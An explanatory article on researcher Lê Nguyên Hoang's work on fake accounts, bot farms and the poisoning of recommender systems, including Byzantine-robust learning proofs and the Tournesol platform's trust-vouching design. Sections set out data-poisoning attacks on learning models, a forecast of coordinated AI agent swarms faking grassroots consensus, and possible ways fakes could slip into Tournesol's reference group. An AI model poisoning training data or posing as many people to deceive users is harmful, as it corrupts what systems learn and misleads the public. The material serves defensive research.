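# Lê Nguyên Hoang on fake accounts, bot farms and disinformation campaigns

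## Who Hoang is, and how fake accounts became central to his view of AI

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician, AI security researcher and science communicator, best known in the French-speaking world for his YouTube channel Science4All. He co-founded and is president of Tournesol, a non-profit platform where people compare videos and judge which ones deserve a wide audience. Since 2021, much of his work has focused on how fake accounts can manipulate the algorithms that decide what billions of people see online. These algorithms learn from user activity, which anyone who controls enough fake accounts can falsify.

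### Career and books

Hoang took an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique in France and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, and was a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. He launched Science4All in April 2012, according to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biography on his website. He wanted researchers to write there about their own subjects. Many friends promised articles but few delivered, so he started writing them himself, and videos followed. The channel had more than 220,000 subscribers, according to an undated profile in Polytechnique Insights, also titled *Lê Nguyên Hoang*.

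After MIT, Hoang worked as a scientist and science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He describes his research there, on the profile of his English-language channel, as the safety and ethics of collaborative machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from many contributors at once. Some contributors may be hostile. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, including lying deliberately, and they look for learning methods that still work with a few such participants.

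If four people honestly estimate a quantity at 4, 5, 5 and 6, and a fifth person lies and enters 1,000, the lie raises the average from 5 to 204. The median, which is the middle value when the numbers are in order, stays at 5. Methods built on this principle protect a learning algorithm as long as the liars remain a minority.

Hoang has since left academia for a company, Calicarpa, though he still publishes research. DeepEnrich, a site that compiles professional profiles, lists him as Calicarpa's co-founder and chief executive since April 2023, and as president of Tournesol since April 2021. Calicarpa works on software security, particularly the risk to customers whose systems depend on other people's code.

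His first book, *La formule du savoir*, published in English as *The Equation of Knowledge*, is about Bayesianism, the view that knowledge consists of degrees of belief which people should revise by the rules of probability. He and the computer scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), on the ethics of AI. He also wrote *Turing à la plage*, a gentler introduction to AI, with Rachid Guerraoui. Tallandier published *La dictature des algorithmes*, by Hoang and Jean-Lou Fourquet, in March 2024.

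### Why he puts recommender systems first

A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses and orders what a platform shows each user. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) explain in *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* that it uses the content people have published and the record of what users do to produce a personal news feed and suggest videos, accounts and groups. To rank these items, the system estimates from past behavior how a given person will react to each one. If many people who finished one video went on to finish another, the second video moves up the list for the next person who watches the first. A click or a like therefore expresses what one user wants and also helps train the algorithm on what to show others.

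Hoang begins his case for the importance of these systems with their reach. In *La bataille de l'information* ("The battle of information"), a 2020 video script on the COVID-19 pandemic, he wrote that YouTube had 2 billion users who together watched a billion hours a day, an average of half an hour each. He added that two-thirds of views came from the platform's recommendations rather than from searches or a friend's advice.

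Elsewhere he gives that share as 70%. The number comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, in an interview with the technology site CNET at a trade show in January 2018. In the public-health paper, it is the share of views that come from recommendations rather than from a search, a subscription feed or an outside link. *Tournesol* (2021), by Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, the first paper about the platform, gives it as a share of the billion hours watched daily and dates it to 2019, though it cites the same 2018 article. The figure is almost nine years old and rests on the word of a company executive. YouTube has since added Shorts, a stream of brief videos that the algorithm serves one after another, and today's share could well be different. Mohan's figure is best read as evidence that recommendations drove most YouTube viewing in 2018.

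Reach alone does not establish influence, since people might have found many of the same videos by themselves. To argue for influence, Hoang draws on psychology, especially the finding that people judge a thing more favorably after repeated exposure to it. He also cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. The company hid some emotionally negative posts from one group and some positive posts from another, and within a week the users' own posts had shifted to match what they saw. Hoang and his co-authors acknowledge in the public-health paper that the shift was slight, but he responds that the intervention was slight too. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, he argued under the name len.hoang.lnh that a platform could rearrange an entire feed, and for much longer than a week. That extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody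 had measured the larger effect, and in the same comments he called the impact of recommender systems "very hard to quantify".

He also sees an effect on the people who make videos. A creator who spends weeks on a difficult subject and gets few views has a reason to pick an easier one next time, so the algorithm influences which videos get made as well as which ones viewers find.

The public-health paper compares recommender systems with other kinds of AI most directly. Public discussion of AI in medicine focused on drug discovery and personalized treatment, which its three authors judged had delivered less than the investment and publicity promised. Recommender systems already reached billions of people daily, and for conditions such as obesity, or COVID-19 before there were vaccines, information and habits were among the best treatments available. The three made this comparison two years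 before ChatGPT appeared, but in 2021 Hoang and his colleagues at Tournesol were already listing conversational systems alongside recommenders as influential algorithms, citing Microsoft's Xiaoice, which had more than 600 million users in China.

On the forum he tied all this to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Many researchers in that field worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any task. Hoang suggested that aligning a recommender might be even harder than aligning AGI, because people must specify the right objective without an AGI to help them. He also thought that aligning recommenders would be good practice for aligning AGI. He expected both efforts to face the political difficulty of getting the leading companies to agree to align their systems at all.

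### What counts as a fake account

Several terms in this debate overlap in everyday use. A fake account hides who controls it or falsely appears to belong to a separate person, and either software or a human may run it. A bot farm runs many fake accounts, using software, paid workers or both. Coordinated inauthentic behavior, a phrase that Facebook popularized, means accounts working together while misleading others about their identity or their coordination.

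Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. In the public-health paper, Hoang and his co-authors stress that misinformation can consist entirely of true statements. For example, an accurate story about a patient who tried an alternative medicine and recovered still misleads readers about what the medicine does.

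The last two terms come from computer security. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence over a system by creating many identities in it. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who has no other account on the system. Reliably requiring it would stop such attacks.

An account might post a city's weather forecast every morning, with a profile that makes clear that software writes every post. Such an account is a bot, but it isn't a fake account, because it misleads nobody about what it is. It would still fail a test of personhood, so a platform that admitted only verified humans would have to make an exception for it or lose a useful service.

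If an agency pays a worker to run fifty profiles by hand, each with its own name, photograph and hobbies, all fifty accounts are fake even though a human writes every post. Using them to praise one another's posts is coordinated inauthentic behavior. If a recommender counts their likes as the opinions of fifty people, the worker has carried out a Sybil attack on it. This is true even when the content is accurate, because the fake accounts still give it popularity it did not earn. The operation becomes disinformation only if the material is misleading and the people behind it know that. Proof of personhood would still let the worker speak, but only as one person.

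A man reads that a common herb cures an infection, believes it, and passes it on to his family. He is spreading misinformation, but he has one account under his own name and would pass any identity check, so measures against fake accounts cannot directly stop him. They might have helped earlier, if the claim reached him because fifty fake profiles had pushed it into his feed. Hoang's later argument has the same limit, because it concerns who gets to influence the algorithm, and much false belief would remain even if that problem were solved perfectly.

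### From drowned information to falsified data

Around the start of 2020, before he turned to fake accounts, Hoang focused in his forum comments on "mute news", important matters that go unnoticed because recommender systems show people other things. He considered the problem neglected. As far as he could tell from outside, YouTube had put its effort into removing or demoting undesirable videos, and he hoped that someone might persuade the company to promote desirable ones as well.

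In his COVID-19 script, Hoang applied the same idea to an emergency. He opened with Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who showed in the 1840s that hand-washing cut deaths among new mothers. Semmelweis failed to convince his colleagues, in part because he called them murderers. Hoang argued that in 2020 the most effective treatment available was a change in the behavior of billions of people, and that good explanations of it were going unwatched. He wrote that misinformation was "perhaps not the biggest problem in this crisis" and that flooding YouTube with quality content seemed more urgent.

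Hoang's evidence was informal. He repeatedly opened YouTube's home page in a private browser window, sometimes through the anonymity network Tor to hide his location, and found almost nothing useful about the pandemic. He also pointed to a hand-washing video by the American YouTuber Mark Rober, which had 13 million views, while two of Rober's lighter videos had 43 million and 79 million. The gap may reflect what audiences prefer as much as what the algorithm does, and the script includes a counterexample, a hand-washing song from Vietnam's health authorities that had drawn 41 million views. Hoang also had a personal stake, since he reported that views of science videos, including his own, were falling. Still, he asked only for perhaps one recommendation in five to be a video that took the pandemic seriously.

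Fake accounts play no part in the script. The adversaries he had in mind in this period were mostly ordinary creators. When he called a recommender's surroundings "Byzantine" on the forum, he meant that every change to the algorithm sets off a scramble among video creators to exploit it. The public-health paper, from the same year, also mentions politically motivated spending to sway public opinion, but most of its argument concerns the good that recommenders could do.

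The script also raises the problem of who should decide which videos are good, which led toward his later position. Hoang thought that the AI of 2020 could not do it, and that no individual could either, because a doctor cannot easily check a video on economics and nobody can watch everything on YouTube. He called for combining algorithms with human expertise. Tournesol attempts this by gathering many people's judgments and using an algorithm to turn them into scores. But once such judgments decide which videos to promote, it matters a great deal whether they come from real people.

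By 2021 that question came first. "Any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", Hoang and colleagues wrote in the Tournesol paper, because a malicious party could fill the data with fabrications, an attack known as data poisoning. They thought the first step toward safe algorithms had to be a large, secure collection of human judgments. Mute news was still among their concerns, but only as one of many, ranging from cyberbullying to existential risk.

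The earlier research on Byzantine participants helps explain why identity matters so much here. The 2021 paper states that no algorithm can protect a system in which most of the data sources are malicious. In the earlier example, the four honest estimates were 4, 5, 5 and 6. If the liar opens five accounts and enters 1,000 from each, the median of the nine values is 1,000, and it offers no more protection than the average did. A defense that requires liars to be a minority therefore depends on the system's ability to tell how many people are behind the accounts. The 2020 remedy has a related weakness, since bot farms can also produce a flood of content, and more cheaply than science teachers can.

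From then on, his papers raised the theme early. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) complained in the opening lines of *Tournesol*, a second paper on the platform, that recommenders run on "insecure data from increasingly many fake accounts". In *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024), which he wrote alone, he included states among the adversaries. He described social media activity and text from the web as heavily poisoned by hate speech, exposed personal data and "state-sponsored propaganda", and he called it deeply unrealistic to assume that all training data are honest.

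That is a mathematical paper about poisoning, so the absence of mute news from its introduction is weak evidence about his wider priorities. The publisher's description of *La dictature des algorithmes*, also from 2024, contains the broader complaint that dangerous algorithms have controlled people's attention for a decade while society ignored the problem. His emphasis may have changed again since then.

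## How fake accounts can steer a recommender system

Hoang's case against today's recommender systems rests on four premises, which he and his co-authors argue for in different papers: the systems learn from user activity, fake accounts can supply that activity cheaply and in bulk, states and firms use fake accounts for this purpose, and the resulting exposure changes what people believe or do. Together, these premises are meant to support the warning Hoang and colleagues gave in 2021 against trusting algorithms trained on "uncontrolled data".

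### From a fake like to a real audience

Recommenders learn from user activity. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani, Hoang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that recommendation has no substitute for this data. Developers could train a language model on books and encyclopedias alone and accept much worse performance, but no book records which videos a given person enjoys. Platforms do have some control over the data, since they delete accounts and can ignore clicks that look automatic.

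Platforms keep their ranking formulas secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a platform shows each new post to 500 people and widens the audience if at least 10% of viewers like it. A dull post gets 20 likes, or 4%, so its audience doesn't grow. If an operator has 60 fake accounts open and like the post, the system counts 80 likes from 560 viewers, about 14%, and shows the post to 5,000 more people.

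If those people also like it at a rate of 4%, the operator needs at least 334 more fake accounts to pass the next test, and that number grows with the audience. But if a post is funny or infuriating, the first 60 fake accounts may be enough, because real users supply the remaining likes. Fake engagement therefore works best for giving an initial push to posts that already have some appeal.

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors describe campaigns in which fake accounts write nothing themselves but systematically like and share real users' posts that match the campaign's message. The real user enjoys the attention and posts more of the same, and readers see only a sincere person. The same paper cites research finding that Chinese state propaganda seemed designed mostly to distract people from awkward subjects, which turns those subjects into mute news.

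### What the mathematics proves

Researchers who study Byzantine participants had mostly analyzed a more powerful attack than data poisoning, in a setting where many users' devices train one model together. In each round, a central server sends out the current model. Each device replies with a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change that would make the model fit that user's data better. The server adds up the gradients and adjusts the model.

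In a gradient attack, a malicious participant can send any numbers and adapt them from round to round. A data poisoner can only invent data and must then compute honestly on it. Some researchers considered gradient attacks unrealistic because trusted parties often own the machines. Poisoning is easier to carry out and harder to detect, as the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains, but it seemed less harmful because of its restrictions.

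Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, which Hoang co-wrote, proved that, under certain conditions, poisoning can do just as much harm. In their system each user *n* has a personal model θₙ, and all users share a common model ρ. Training looks for the models that minimize

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data Dₙ, and R is a penalty that grows as the personal model moves away from the common one. The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to move ρ to a chosen target. If a gradient attack that settles down over time can do this, then some set of invented data can bring ρ as close to the target as the attacker wants.

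The proof converts one attack into the other in two steps. Because the false gradient settles at a fixed value, the attacker can find a personal model whose true gradient is almost the same. The attacker then generates many questions and answers them as that model would, until the algorithm learns it. The second step works because the proof assumes that the algorithm learns any user's preferences once that user has supplied enough data. The attacker exploits a property that honest users want in a personalized system.

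One experiment tested the attack on images of handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the common model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. When the penalty R was the square of the distance between models, the attacker succeeded. A version that used only poisoned data needed 2,000 invented examples against 60,000 honest ones. When R was the plain distance, the gradient attack failed. The squared distance works like an average, in that a user pulls the common model harder the further away their own model is, while the plain distance works like a median and limits every user to the same maximum pull.

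The theorem assumes that the measures of error are convex, meaning roughly that any low point is the lowest point. Deep neural networks generally break this assumption, although the authors argue that the result essentially applies to retraining a network's last layer. They didn't test an attack on a working platform, where engineers also filter suspicious activity. Their result removes one reason to think poisoning is mild, but it can't be used to calculate the damage to any particular feed.

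Capping each account's influence and taking the median both fail once one person controls enough accounts. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a good result once half of the accounts are malicious, because nothing in the data then shows which half is honest.

When fewer than half of the accounts are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than *F*/(*N* − *F*) times the largest disagreement between honest users, where *F* is the number of malicious accounts and *N* is the total. With 20 malicious accounts in 100, that is 20/80, or a quarter of the disagreement. An error of that size does little harm when honest users nearly agree, but it gives an attacker a lot of room to shift the result on a subject such as hate speech, where honest users disagree sharply about which words to remove.

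El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply a similar bound to very large models. They calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, nobody can guarantee a squared error below about a million. Spread evenly, such an error comes to about a thousandth per parameter, so the harm depends on whether the attacker can concentrate it in the parameters that matter most. The researchers call one in a thousand extremely optimistic, given how many fake accounts Facebook reports.

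### How many accounts are fake

The 2021 Tournesol paper and both of the 2022 papers give 6 billion as the number of fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019. A later forum post by another author, who thanks Hoang for comments and contributions, puts the number at 30 billion without giving a period. The yearly totals in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) clear this up. VAB, a video advertising trade body that competes with social media for advertisers' money, compiled the totals from data published by Meta, Facebook's owner.

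| Year | Fake accounts Facebook acted on (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.34 |
| 2019 | 6.50 |
| 2020 | 5.80 |
| 2021 | 6.50 |
| 2022 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 2.62 |
| 2024 | 4.33 |
| 2025 | 3.50 |

The years 2018 to 2023 add up to 30.6 billion, so the post's number fits a six-year total.

None of these figures measures how many fake accounts are in use at any one time. Facebook often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A script that opens a new account each time Facebook deletes the last one can therefore add a thousand accounts to the total without ever having more than one live. The total also includes personal profiles that people made for a business or a pet, but it leaves out the millions of attempts to create fake accounts that Meta says it blocks every day.

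The share of active users who are fake is a better guide to what a recommender learns from. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), on its work against disinformation in Europe, Meta estimates that fake accounts made up 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Its estimates for the first two quarters were 3% and 4%, but of monthly users, so the apparent rise may come partly from the change of base. Meta's next enforcement report, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of 2026 and lists two exceptions to a generally steady picture, neither of which is fake accounts.

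The forum post also claims that on many platforms most accounts are probably fake. This is true of Facebook if every account ever opened is counted, since the company has removed more than 38 billion and has a little over 3 billion monthly users. For most active accounts to be fake, Meta's estimate of the fake share would have to be too low by a factor of ten. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt the estimate because they come across fake profiles themselves. Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer a low number. But the post gives no evidence of an error that large, or that most accounts on any other platform are fake.

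Even so, 5% is fifty times the share that El-Mhamdi and his co-authors used in their calculation, although many of these accounts are used to send spam, not to influence what the recommender learns. An operator also doesn't need to control most of a platform's accounts. The International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), a Georgian election monitor, identified 1,551 fake accounts that had inflated the likes on a single Facebook post by the pro-government channel TV Imedi on May 26, 2026, Georgia's Independence Day. ISFED (2026) reported that 1,343 of them were gone by July 22. Fifteen hundred accounts are a tiny share of 3 billion, but they can make up a large part of the response to one post. ISFED's findings show that the post's popularity was inflated, but they don't show how many more people saw it.

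Producing accounts in bulk is cheap. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly from Pakistan, that a script had created in bursts and that then sat idle so they would look older. Some had unpronounceable Hindi names. Meta thinks one group probably built the accounts for another to use. In July 2026 alone, the company removed more than 3.6 million accounts linked to fraud, most of them empty and inactive, according to Digi.no's *3,7 millioner svindelkontoer er fjernet fra Facebook og Instagram* (2026). Both sets of accounts were meant for scams, but idle accounts can also be kept for use in an election. Maintaining them until then costs more than opening them, and Meta's figures don't include that cost.

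### Who runs the campaigns

States run such operations. Between 2017 and 2024, Meta removed 39 covert networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China, according to Social Media Today. Meta made these attributions itself, and the counts include only the networks it caught. Companies and profiteers run such operations too. *Récits et contre-récit*, by France's advisory council on digital affairs (CNNum), cites a Harvard finding that the main Facebook groups promoting the 2022 "freedom convoy" protests came from fake accounts tied to content farms, which mass-produce posts for profit.

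China's Spamouflage is among the largest known operations but gained few real followers. Meta took down 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages in August 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook china disinformation campaign transparency report*, and linked the operation to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Clusters of accounts posted on a regular schedule with gaps for meals, as if their operators shared an office.

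A much smaller network targeted Poland in 2025. Meta removed four Facebook accounts, 12 pages and 21 Instagram accounts, the Odessa Journal reported. The operators had spent about $1,800 on ads, and in some of them they posed as representatives of the ruling Civic Coalition. About 3,500 accounts followed the network.

Portal Kombat, which the forum post gives as an example of propaganda that exploits recommenders, fits the argument less well than it seems to because it consists of websites rather than fake accounts. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 as a network of at least 193 websites that relayed pro-Russian material, and traced it to a company in Crimea. Its targets included France, Germany, Poland and the United States, according to Confrontations Europe's *Forme et fond de la désinformation* (2025). Such websites can fill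 search results and the training data of language models, but they affect social media feeds only if someone shares them. The same article describes a closer match, a set of fake German Facebook profiles of supposed Netflix employees, which posted pro-Russian messages about the war in Ukraine.

The highest-stakes case is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on November 24 with about 23% of the vote after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6. Declassified intelligence documents described payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote.

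The surge, the result and the annulment are documented. Moscow denied the allegation that Russia directed the campaign, and the documents released at the time did not prove it. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's rivals, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him. It is still unknown how many votes any of this changed.

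### Accounts run by AI

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors warned early that generative AI was making fake accounts much easier to create and manage. They thought the usual assumption in robust learning, that attackers are a minority, might soon fail. Meta's 5% figure suggests that fake accounts are still a minority on Facebook, but the people who run them are certainly using AI now.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Russian network that targeted sub-Saharan Africa with AI-generated content disguised as grassroots news. It also describes a Pakistani network that used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate photorealistic video. An Iranian operation divided its accounts into "creators", such as fake political scientists, and "amplifiers" that spread their posts. Meta removed the operation in late 2025, before it had built a real audience. Two Six Technologies,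 which sells this kind of analysis, reports in its blog post *More sophistication, less slop* that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X have used AI for images and translation.

In all these cases, people seem to have used AI as a tool. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry about something more autonomous in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science. They describe groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate with one another, and adjust to people's reactions. Such agents could join a community, vary what they write, and create the impression that many independent people share a view. The article is a forecast based on existing capabilities and reports no measurements of such a swarm at work.

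Agents like these would defeat the checks that catch lazy operators, such as searches for identical posts or for activity that follows office hours. They would still need accounts, and Meta's 2026 threat report credits many of its detections to registration data, coordination patterns and tips from partners. AI does less to disguise these signals. Making posts easier to write may therefore matter less than making it easier to open accounts that avoid removal.

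### Whether the exposure changes anyone

The weakest of the four premises is that all this changes what people believe or do. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the best-known operation, which Russia ran during the 2016 US election. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to what had appeared in their feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the users who saw the most Russian posts were already strong Republicans. Posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

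France's Institut Jean Nicod, which studies the mind and society, reached a similar view of the wider evidence. Institut Nicod (2025) described disinformation as a fairly marginal part of a larger information crisis, visible but infrequent, with limited effect on behavior. The institute gave more weight to the decline of the media, the exploitation of ambiguity, and conditions such as isolation, poverty and distrust of institutions.

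Other French experts sound more alarmed. The Académie des technologies' *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l’ère numérique* (2026) blames "toxic information", amplified by recommenders and AI, for polarization and a loss of trust. But the academy's term covers any false or manipulative content that impairs people's understanding, whoever posts it, so the two reports disagree less than they appear to. The fact-checking organization Science Feedback (2025) found false or misleading content in 20% of TikTok posts on public-interest topics. That is frequent, but the figure includes sincere mistakes. It also found that low-credibility YouTube accounts got eight times as many interactions per follower as credible ones, so misleading material may not need fake accounts to do well.

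The best reply to Eady and his co-authors is that they tested something narrower than the premise, because they counted only posts by Russian accounts in people's feeds. If those accounts had liked an angry post by a real American and helped it spread, the readers of that post would not have counted as exposed. Twitter had also begun ranking feeds by algorithm only in 2016, so the study is a weak test of what happens when someone manipulates a recommender. An article in Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026) also describes a kind of laundering, in which traditional media pick up a false story from social networks, give it legitimacy, and send it back to a larger audience.

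Part of this reply comes from a paper by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and six others, which describes campaigns that reward real users for posting the desired message. They did not write it as an answer to Eady's study, and Hoang seems not to have answered that study or the Nicod report directly. The reply only identifies effects that nobody has measured well, and which may turn out to be small. Meta has reported many networks that never found an audience, which suggests the effects are small, although the operations it catches may be the clumsier ones.

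Hoang's distrust of the algorithms can be justified even if fake accounts persuade few people. If the 1,551 accounts in Georgia changed nobody's mind, they still made one post look more popular than it was. A recommender trained on those likes would have been using misleading data about what Georgians wanted to see.

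## How Tournesol limits the influence of fake accounts

Tournesol is a recommender meant to use data that attackers would find hard to falsify. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said it came partly from his worries, as a science YouTuber, about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. He and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time.

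Users choose two YouTube videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. Tournesol turns each user's comparisons into video scores, then combines everyone's scores into one public score per video, between -100 and 100. A browser extension puts high-scoring videos on YouTube's home page.

Anyone can open a Tournesol account, including someone who runs a bot farm. Tournesol has no proof of personhood, so it bases each account's voting rights on the evidence that the account belongs to a separate person.

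### Trusted email domains

The oldest evidence Tournesol uses to tell real accounts from fake ones is the user's email address. Tournesol's managers keep a list of domains from which they think nobody is likely to create many fake accounts, and a user who confirms an address at one of them counts as verified. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues gave @epfl.ch, @who.int and @rsf.org, the domain of Reporters Without Borders, as examples. The World Health Organization gives addresses to people it has hired, so anyone with a who.int address has passed its identity check. Google and Proton give an address to anyone who asks, often several, so @gmail.com and @proton.me don't qualify.

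Personal domains don't qualify either, because the owner can create any number of addresses. Even if the owner is honest, a hacker who took over the domain could do the same. The institutions on the list face this risk too. An intruder who controls a university's mail server can create thousands of trusted accounts, compared with the single account gained by stealing one professor's password.

Security Boulevard's *330 custom email domains and what this tells us about how attackers* (2025) describes a campaign that registered 330 domains to create fake accounts. The domains looked like legitimate new registrations, and blocklists of throwaway domains would never have included them. Tournesol avoids this problem because it lists the domains it trusts instead of the ones it distrusts, so buying a new domain gives an attacker no advantage over using Gmail.

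Hoang and colleagues still called the method "highly imperfect". It doesn't rule out fake accounts, since a researcher with posts at two universities may have two trusted addresses. They thought a perhaps more important fault was that it shuts out most potential contributors, such as a nurse or bus driver who may well have only a Gmail address.

### How vouching spreads trust

Tournesol addresses this exclusion through vouching. Any user can state that another account belongs to a real person who uses no other account on the platform. The statement covers only identity, so people can vouch for a friend whose taste in videos they dislike. In the 2021 design, a newcomer needed a set amount of vouching to become certified. Later versions replaced this threshold with a trust score between 0 and 1.

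The algorithm that calculates trust, LipschiTrust, is a relative of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by the links they receive. It repeats this calculation until the numbers settle:

trust of *m* = the smaller of 1 and [start of *m* + 0.8 × Σ trust of *n* / (vouches given by *n* + 5)]

The sum runs over every user *n* who has vouched for *m*. In the 2023 version of their second paper on the platform, Hoang and colleagues set the starting value at 0.8 for a user with a verified email and at 0 for everyone else. Tournesol's *Trust propagation*, a documentation page for the platform's Solidago software, gives the same default. Two vouches from other verified users are enough to raise a user from 0.8 to the maximum of 1, which means full trust, if those two have vouched for nobody else.

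The 0.8 in the formula is a decay factor, so trust shrinks each time it passes from one person to another. The 5 represents a "sink", as if every user had also vouched for five imaginary accounts whose share of the trust disappears. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on 0.8/6, or about 0.13. A user who vouches for five people passes on 0.08 to each, or 0.40 in total, and one who vouches for a thousand passes on less than 0.001 to each, or about 0.80 in total.

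The sink makes a careless vouch less harmful. It also means that vouching for a second friend lowers the first friend's share only from 0.13 to 0.11. Without the sink, that share would fall by half, which would give people a reason to vouch for fewer people.

The cap of 1 matters most for popular people. Suppose a thousand fully trusted fans each give their only vouch to the same YouTuber. Without the cap, she would have a trust of more than 130, and anyone who stole her account could pass a large amount of it on to fake accounts. The cap makes her count as one fully trusted person, however many fans she has.

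Hoang and colleagues prove that a single user's vouches can add at most 4 times that user's own trust to the rest of the network. The user can pass on at most 0.8 of their trust, and the people who receive it can pass on at most 0.8 of what they got. If this continues indefinitely, the total is at most 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times the user's own trust.

Tournesol limits what fake accounts gain by vouching for one another. If a fully trusted user vouches for a thousand fakes and each fake vouches for all the others, the fakes' combined trust is about 3.9. Adding more fakes brings the total closer to 4 but never above it. If no trusted user vouches for any of them, they have no trust, because every chain of vouches has to begin with a verified email.

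This caution also makes it hard for honest newcomers to reach full trust, because few people know enough Tournesol users who could vouch for them. A newcomer with a Gmail address needs eight vouches, even if every voucher is fully trusted and has vouched for nobody else. If the vouchers have each vouched for five people, the newcomer needs thirteen.

### What a thousand fakes can do to a score

Tournesol doesn't ignore people without trust. On each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who has rated it, and this total is the video's trusted weight. It then gives the less trusted raters extra voting rights, which can add up to at most

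2 + 0.1 × trusted weight

No account can have a voting right above 1. If the only two people who have rated a video both use Gmail, each gets a full vote. If a thousand fake accounts join ten fully trusted raters, the fake accounts share 3 votes and get 0.003 each. These figures assume public ratings. Users can also rate privately, for example if they fear retaliation from an employer or a government, but a private rating counts half as much.

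This is what a thousand fakes without any trust get, depending on how many fully trusted people have rated the same video:

| Trusted raters | Votes the fakes share | Fakes' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

The fake accounts hold most of the votes until a third trusted person rates the video. No algorithm can guarantee a good result against a malicious majority, so Tournesol needs another limit for videos with few raters.

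Tournesol limits each user's influence through the way it combines votes. It uses a variant of the median that also pulls every score toward 0, and each user can pull the other way only as hard as their voting right allows. Tournesol sets the sensitivity to 0.1, so a full vote can move the underlying score *x* by at most 0.1. The site displays 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), so near the middle of the scale a full vote can move the displayed score by up to about 10 points.

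If a thousand fake accounts are a video's only raters, they can raise *x* to 0.2, which the site displays as 19.6. That is more than a video with a single rater can reach (about 10), but low compared with the scores of individual users, most of which are around 50 under the settings that Hoang and colleagues chose.

When trusted people have rated a video, fake accounts have less effect the more those people agree. If ten trusted raters all place a video at 50, three fake votes barely move its score, because the ten still determine the median. If five of them love it and five dislike it, its score is about 0, and the same three votes can lift it to 29. This matches the theorem on malicious accounts, in which attackers also gain most where honest users disagree.

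### Security proofs, size and membership

Hoang and colleagues chose the settings by running the software on all of Tournesol's data and looking at how the scores were distributed. When one setting was too high, only videos with many comparisons could get a very high or very low score. They worried that if it was too low, a single comparison could produce an extreme score. These trials covered ordinary use, so they can't show how much the scores would change if someone bribed a verified user or broke into a university's mail server.

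Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no security proof yet for the method that estimates how uncertain each score is, which the software relies on when it combines scores. Another weak point is the step that rescales individual scores before the software combines them into a public one. Someone who rates only excellent videos uses the slider differently from someone who rates bad ones too, so the software adjusts everyone's scores to match a reference group. In the 2023 version, this group was the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1. Hoang and colleagues chose to favor accuracy over security within the group because the platform had so few active users.

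One vouch from a verified user who has vouched for nobody else is enough to pass the 0.1 threshold. A patient attacker could therefore get a fake account into the reference group by comparing many videos. It is unclear how much damage the account could do there.

According to Hoang and colleagues, more than 7,000 people had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos on Tournesol by August 2023, and users were adding over 2,000 comparisons a week.

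More recent figures are for people who have installed the browser extension. Tournesol's page in Mozilla's add-on store listed 1,707 Firefox users in May 2026, and Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* lists more than 4,000 Chrome users in February. The extension shows recommendations to people without an account, so many of these users may never have rated anything.

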